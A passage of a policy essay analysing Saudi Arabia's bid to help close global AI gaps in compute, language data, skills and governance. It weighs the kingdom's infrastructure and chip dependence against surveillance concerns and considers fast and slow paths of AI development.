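On the sidelines, Alghamdi met a World Bank vice president, Germany's digital minister and Gilbert Houngbo, the head of the International Labour Organization. Asharq Al-Awsat's *SDAIA President Highlights Saudi Leadership in Responsible AI Governance During Geneva Meetings* lists the subjects as cooperation on data and AI, rules for new technologies, and future risks to societies and labour markets. He also met Khaled El-Enany, the director general of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. They discussed partnerships for developing ethical policies on AI, according to Arab News' *Saudi, UNESCO officials discuss AI cooperation* (2026). Neither newspaper mentions any agreements, so the meetings are better evidence of Saudi diplomatic effort than of progress on closing any of the gaps.

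SDAIA also held a session at the Dialogue with the DCO and the International Center for AI Research and Ethics (ICAIRE), based in Riyadh under UNESCO's auspices. The DCO launched a guidebook on ethical AI, according to RNA News' *DCO, SDAIA and ICAIRE Convene High-Level Session* (2026).

Alghamdi used the Geneva meetings to invite officials to UNESCO's fourth Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which SDAIA organised in Riyadh from 14 to 17 September with UNESCO and ICAIRE. More than 60 ministers and international representatives came. After a closed ministerial meeting on the second day, Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and ICAIRE issued a joint statement. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026) describes it as a call for stronger cooperation. The statement came from the three hosts, so it doesn't show that the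 visiting governments made any commitments.

In his speech to the forum, Alghamdi urged participants to turn shared principles into action (Hassan, 2026, *‘Turn shared principles into action,’ Saudi AI chief tells UNESCO forum*). At the opening press briefing, he warned of the risks of giving AI systems important decisions without enough oversight. But he said the aim was for governance to keep up with innovation, not to slow it down, according to the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah. Two days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had urged the industry to slow down.

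Alghamdi's position would be easier to defend if governments could write rules as fast as companies build models. The United Nations (2026) warned, when announcing the first report of its scientific panel on AI, that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. If that is right, governance can catch up only through much faster rule-making or slower AI development, and Alghamdi ruled out slowing development.

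### Computing capacity

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives the best recent overview of the gaps. The General Assembly created the panel in 2025, and its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. They finished the report days before the Geneva meeting and plan a full one for 2027. They argue that the AI divide is partly about access to the technology and partly about whether a country can influence how others develop it.

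The gap in compute is the easiest to measure. The table gives the panel's figures for 2025.

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Notable AI models produced | 59 | 35 | 13 |

The United States had five times as much of this computing power as China but produced only 1.7 times as many notable models. A shortage of chips therefore doesn't keep a country out of AI development altogether, although "notable" covers models of very different ability. The first row shows where the clusters are, not who may use them. A company in Nairobi can rent chips in Virginia if it can pay and the supplier is willing.

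The panel's proposed remedies include investing in local data centres, which need reliable power and clear laws to attract private money. It also suggests that companies offer local developers computing credits and favourable access to their models. Because developing AI has become expensive, coalitions of countries may have to pool their chips, data, money and staff. António Guterres has proposed a Global Fund on AI that could pay for some of this.

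Each of these could fail. A local data centre may go underused if a country has few developers, or become outdated before it has paid for itself. Credits last only as long as the company keeps granting them. A coalition has to agree on where to put the chips and who gets to use them first.

The Saudi offer is closest to a shared hub, in which the kingdom would host computing capacity for countries that can't build their own. That could be cheaper than dozens of small national sites. But the panel warns that a supplier can pressure its customers by threatening to withdraw compute. A country that moved its work from an American cloud to a Saudi one would be less dependent only if it could switch between the two.

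### Data and languages

People speak more than 7,000 languages, but AI developers build and test their models for only a small fraction of them. The United Nations panel cites an estimate that more than 1,000 languages now have the social, digital and data foundations for meaningful inclusion in AI, and it recommends public data sets and tests for them. Funding a data set would probably not be enough for most of the other 6,000 or so, since there may be little written or recorded material to put in it.

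Alswaha's answer was to develop language models, which he linked to the kingdom's place at the heart of the Arab and Islamic worlds. Arabic is a sensible place for Saudi Arabia to start, because a good Arabic model could be useful in more than 20 countries. It would do much less for the rest of the Islamic world, where most people speak languages such as Urdu, Bengali or Indonesian. Arabic also already has much more text available than most of the languages that AI developers neglect.

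A language model also reflects choices about culture. Al-Eqtisadiah lists respect for customs and beliefs among Saudi Arabia's seven principles for responsible AI. Applying that principle to a model means deciding which customs and whose beliefs to respect, and users in Morocco or Lebanon may not want Saudi officials to make that decision.

Countries can also adapt open-weight models to their own languages. Sensitive data can then stay in the country, and the developer can't take the model away. But retraining a model can weaken or remove its safeguards, and its original developer can't see or stop misuse. Models already produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. Safeguards designed for American users could easily miss a scam in East Africa that involves mobile payments and a local language.

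Research on AI's economic effects has a related gap, because most studies cover rich countries, large firms and formal jobs. Even these studies disagree. Employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. A labour ministry in a poorer country can't assume that either result applies there. The International Labour Organization could help collect better evidence, which would be a more useful outcome of Alghamdi's meeting with Houngbo than another statement of principles.

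### Skills

There is no single measure of the skills gap. The panel reports that around a third of teachers used AI in 2024, and that those who didn't most often cited a lack of knowledge and skills. Even in advanced economies, most governments also lack the technical staff to understand rapid changes in AI and adapt their rules.

The panel suggests joint doctorates between leading and partner universities, regional residencies for AI researchers, AI lessons in schools and retraining for public servants. These measures would take years to have much effect, and people trained at a government's expense may leave to work for companies abroad.

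Saudi Arabia may also be drawing AI professionals away from poorer countries. MCIT's *World Bank 2026 Report Highlights Saudi Arabia's Progress in AI Investment* (2026) says that the kingdom had one of the highest net inflows of AI professionals in 2025, relative to its number of LinkedIn members. This is good for the kingdom, but if the newcomers came mostly from poorer countries, recruiting them would widen the gap that Saudi officials want to close. MCIT doesn't say where they came from. Some may also send back money and knowledge or return home with more experience.

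Skills also need institutions to support them. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. This worked because a network of clinics was already in place to treat the patients the AI identified. In a district without eye doctors, the same software would mostly have produced diagnoses that nobody could act on.

### A voice in the rules

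According to a UN trade and development agency figure in the panel's report, 118 countries take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

The first figure predates the two-day Global Dialogue, which delegations from 163 countries attended. If all 163 were among the UN's 193 members, 30 members were absent, so at least 88 of the 118 excluded countries attended. Measured by attendance alone, the Dialogue closed most of this gap.

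Attendance is a weak measure of influence, however. The Dialogue can't bind anyone, and private companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. Companies therefore make many of the important decisions, such as what safeguards a model has and when to release it. Governments that want to question those decisions need people who can test models themselves. The panel recommends national and regional AI safety institutes and temporary placements for regulators, but a small institute may be unable to test models if developers refuse it access.

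Saudi Arabia is better represented than most. The Geneva delegation included Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, a member of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, according to MCIT's *Saudi Arabia to Participate with Ministerial Delegation in Global AI Governance Dialogue* (2026). The scientific panel has no Saudi member, though it includes experts from the United Arab Emirates and Egypt. SDAIA's spokesman, Saeed Al-Shahrani, says in Al-Eqtisadiah that the kingdom has moved from adopting AI to helping develop the rules for it. He notes that the kingdom began work on its AI ethics principles in 2021, the year UNESCO adopted its own, and published them in 2022.

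### What Saudi Arabia brings and what it lacks

Saudi data centre capacity grew from 68 megawatts (MW) in 2021 to 440 MW in 2025, or about 60% a year. It reached 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, according to MCIT. The first-quarter rise equals an annual rate of only about 27%, but capacity comes online in large blocks, so a single quarter is weak evidence of the trend.

These figures are small next to the American ones. Meta plans to expand a single data centre in Louisiana to 5,000 MW, according to a story in Asharq Al-Awsat. Saudi Arabia's entire data centre capacity, including what runs ordinary websites and government databases, is about 9% of that. The comparison is a little unfair because Meta hasn't finished building, but Saudi capacity would have to grow enormously for the country to become a hub for much of the world.

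Saudi Arabia plans to expand its data centre capacity. Indiplomacy describes SDAIA's Hexagon as the world's largest government data centre, at 480 MW. This is more than MCIT's total for the whole country, so presumably either most of Hexagon is still unbuilt or the ministry doesn't count government sites. In either case, adding the two figures together would be a mistake.

Money is less of a problem. MCIT says the World Bank's 2026 report on AI puts Saudi Arabia among the top ten countries for private AI investment, and that the kingdom combines tax incentives with special economic zones to attract data centres. The technology workforce has grown from 150,000 in 2018 to about 426,000. SDAIA also runs a platform that lets more than 60 government bodies exchange data, which other governments might want to copy. The ministry itself selected these findings from the World Bank's report, and Alswaha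 sat on the high-level panel that advised on it.

Saudi Arabia's main gap is its lack of control over the supply of chips. The United Nations panel finds that a single company holds at least 80% of the world market at each of several steps in the supply chain. These companies include ASML in Europe for the most advanced chip-making machines, TSMC in East Asia for making the chips, and NVIDIA in the United States for designing them. No Saudi company does any of this at a comparable level. The United States has also restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022, so the kingdom's plans depend on American policy as well as on NVIDIA's prices.

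Saudi Arabia can build data centres faster by buying advanced chips than by developing its own, but a single foreign government could block the purchases. Alswaha has sought partnerships on AI infrastructure and semiconductors in Silicon Valley and met the heads of Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, according to headlines on MCIT's website. These steps are sensible, but they also show that the essential suppliers are American.

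The kingdom depends on foreign models too. The United States and China produced 94 of the 107 notable models in the panel's count for 2025. A Saudi hub could run open-weight models without permission from their developers, but the most capable American models are closed. The panel expects national security concerns to limit access to the most powerful models, and a hub without them would have less to offer.

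### Objections to the Saudi role

One objection is that the call is a sales pitch. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Alswaha presented the kingdom as the ideal partner for closing the computing gap. He cited its abundant energy, capital and land, according to Okaz. MCIT's *Saudi Arabia a Trusted Global Partner in Building the AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the benefits for innovators and investors. In Geneva, six months after Davos, Alswaha presented much the same assets as a contribution to fairness.

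Saudi Arabia has a commercial motive, as one would expect of a country trying to reduce its dependence on oil. Its offer could still be useful, because a new supplier could lower prices for everyone even if it cared only about profit. But a commercial hub will serve the customers who pay most, and they are unlikely to be in the poorest countries. Saudi Arabia could address this by reserving part of its capacity for those countries at a published price, with clear limits on when it may cut them off. There is no sign of such an offer in the accounts of the Geneva speech.

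The objection about surveillance and rights is more serious. The United Nations panel warns that AI has expanded governments' ability to monitor whole populations, and that the concentration of AI could enable "authoritarian capture". It doesn't single out Saudi Arabia, but the kingdom is an absolute monarchy whose courts have imposed long prison sentences for social media posts. SDAIA is in charge of national data, and security and intelligence chiefs sat on its first board. A foreign government or company that stored data in Saudi Arabia would have to trust these institutions not to look at it, or encrypt it well enough that they couldn't.

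Saudi officials reply that they support responsible AI. Their principles include fairness, data privacy and information security, and Alghamdi points to risk management tools and accountability mechanisms. The delegation to Geneva included the Saudi Human Rights Commission, a government body. MCIT says that data on SDAIA's exchange platform stay in the systems of the bodies that own them. This reduces the risk of a leak from one enormous database, but an agency that can query 60 systems may not need its own copy of the data.

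This reply is weak mainly because the Saudi government supervises itself. Privacy principles protect people only if a court or regulator can enforce them against the state, including its security services. Published independent audits of the data centres would be more persuasive than further principles.

ICAIRE could in theory provide some independent scrutiny, since UNESCO supports it. However, according to *Riyadh hosting UNESCO Global Forum affirms its advanced standing* (Hassan, 2026), ICAIRE said that hosting the September forum affirmed Riyadh's "advanced standing as an active partner" in AI governance. A centre that praises its host this way may still do good research, but it would probably find it awkward to criticise Saudi surveillance.

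There is still a reasonable case for a mediating state. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a widening technological gap that separates the AI superpowers from middle powers and developing countries. A country other than the two leaders, with spare money and energy, could host talks and offer a third source of computing capacity. The attendance in Riyadh showed that Saudi Arabia can bring people together. Small states such as Barbados may also find it easier to meet a Saudi minister than the head of an American AI company.

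How well Saudi Arabia could mediate depends on the terms on which it can import American chips. If the United States allowed exports only on condition that Chinese companies stay out of Saudi data centres, the kingdom would have little room to connect East and West. It would probably do better as a go-between for middle powers and developing countries, because neither group can cut off its supplies. On balance, other governments have good reason to accept Saudi money for training and language data, but to be much more careful about moving sensitive data to Riyadh.

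### Which gaps matter on a fast or slow path

If AI soon speeds up its own development, access to compute and the best models would matter much more. A country's existing chips would run increasingly capable AI workers, and a country without chips would have to rent them from others. New data centres take years to build, so any that Saudi Arabia starts after the acceleration begins might be finished too late to help its partners. Developers might also keep their best models for their own research or sell them only at home.

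A say in the rules would matter most on this path, but it would also be hardest to use, because the Global Dialogue meets once a year. If AI were progressing ten times as fast as today, about ten years of change at the current pace would happen between meetings. Poorer countries would need some way to take part in decisions between meetings, such as a permanent technical body or a regional safety institute.

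The language gap might shrink without much help, since very capable AI could probably learn from smaller amounts of text, but someone who speaks the language would still have to check that the safeguards work. Technical training would lose some of its value if AI could do most of the technical work, but governments would have a greater need for people who can supervise it.

A fast path would also open a gap that Alswaha didn't name. The United Nations panel warns that if AI shifts income from workers to the owners of capital in a few countries, governments that rely on taxing labour could lose revenue. Free access to an AI model would not replace that revenue. Owning a share of the data centres might then matter more to a country than where they are located.

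On a slow path, existing abilities keep getting cheaper and spread through open-weight models. Most countries could then afford enough computing power for everyday uses, and the compute gap would matter mainly to those that want to train frontier models. Skills, local data and working institutions would determine who benefits. Electricity reached factories decades before it clearly raised productivity, because owners first had to redesign them around electric motors. Hospitals and ministries may need similar changes before AI helps them much.

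Training programmes suit this path well, because a student who starts a doctorate in 2027 would finish while the skills were still scarce. Large data centres are a riskier investment. If demand grew slowly, Saudi Arabia could have more capacity than it could sell at a profit, although its customers would benefit from the low prices.

A government that doesn't know which path AGI development will take should probably start with measures that help on both. Safety tests in local languages and public servants who can test AI systems are useful however fast AI develops. Both are cheap compared with data centres, and neither needs an American export licence. Alswaha's speech gave more prominence to infrastructure and energy, the things Saudi Arabia has to sell.
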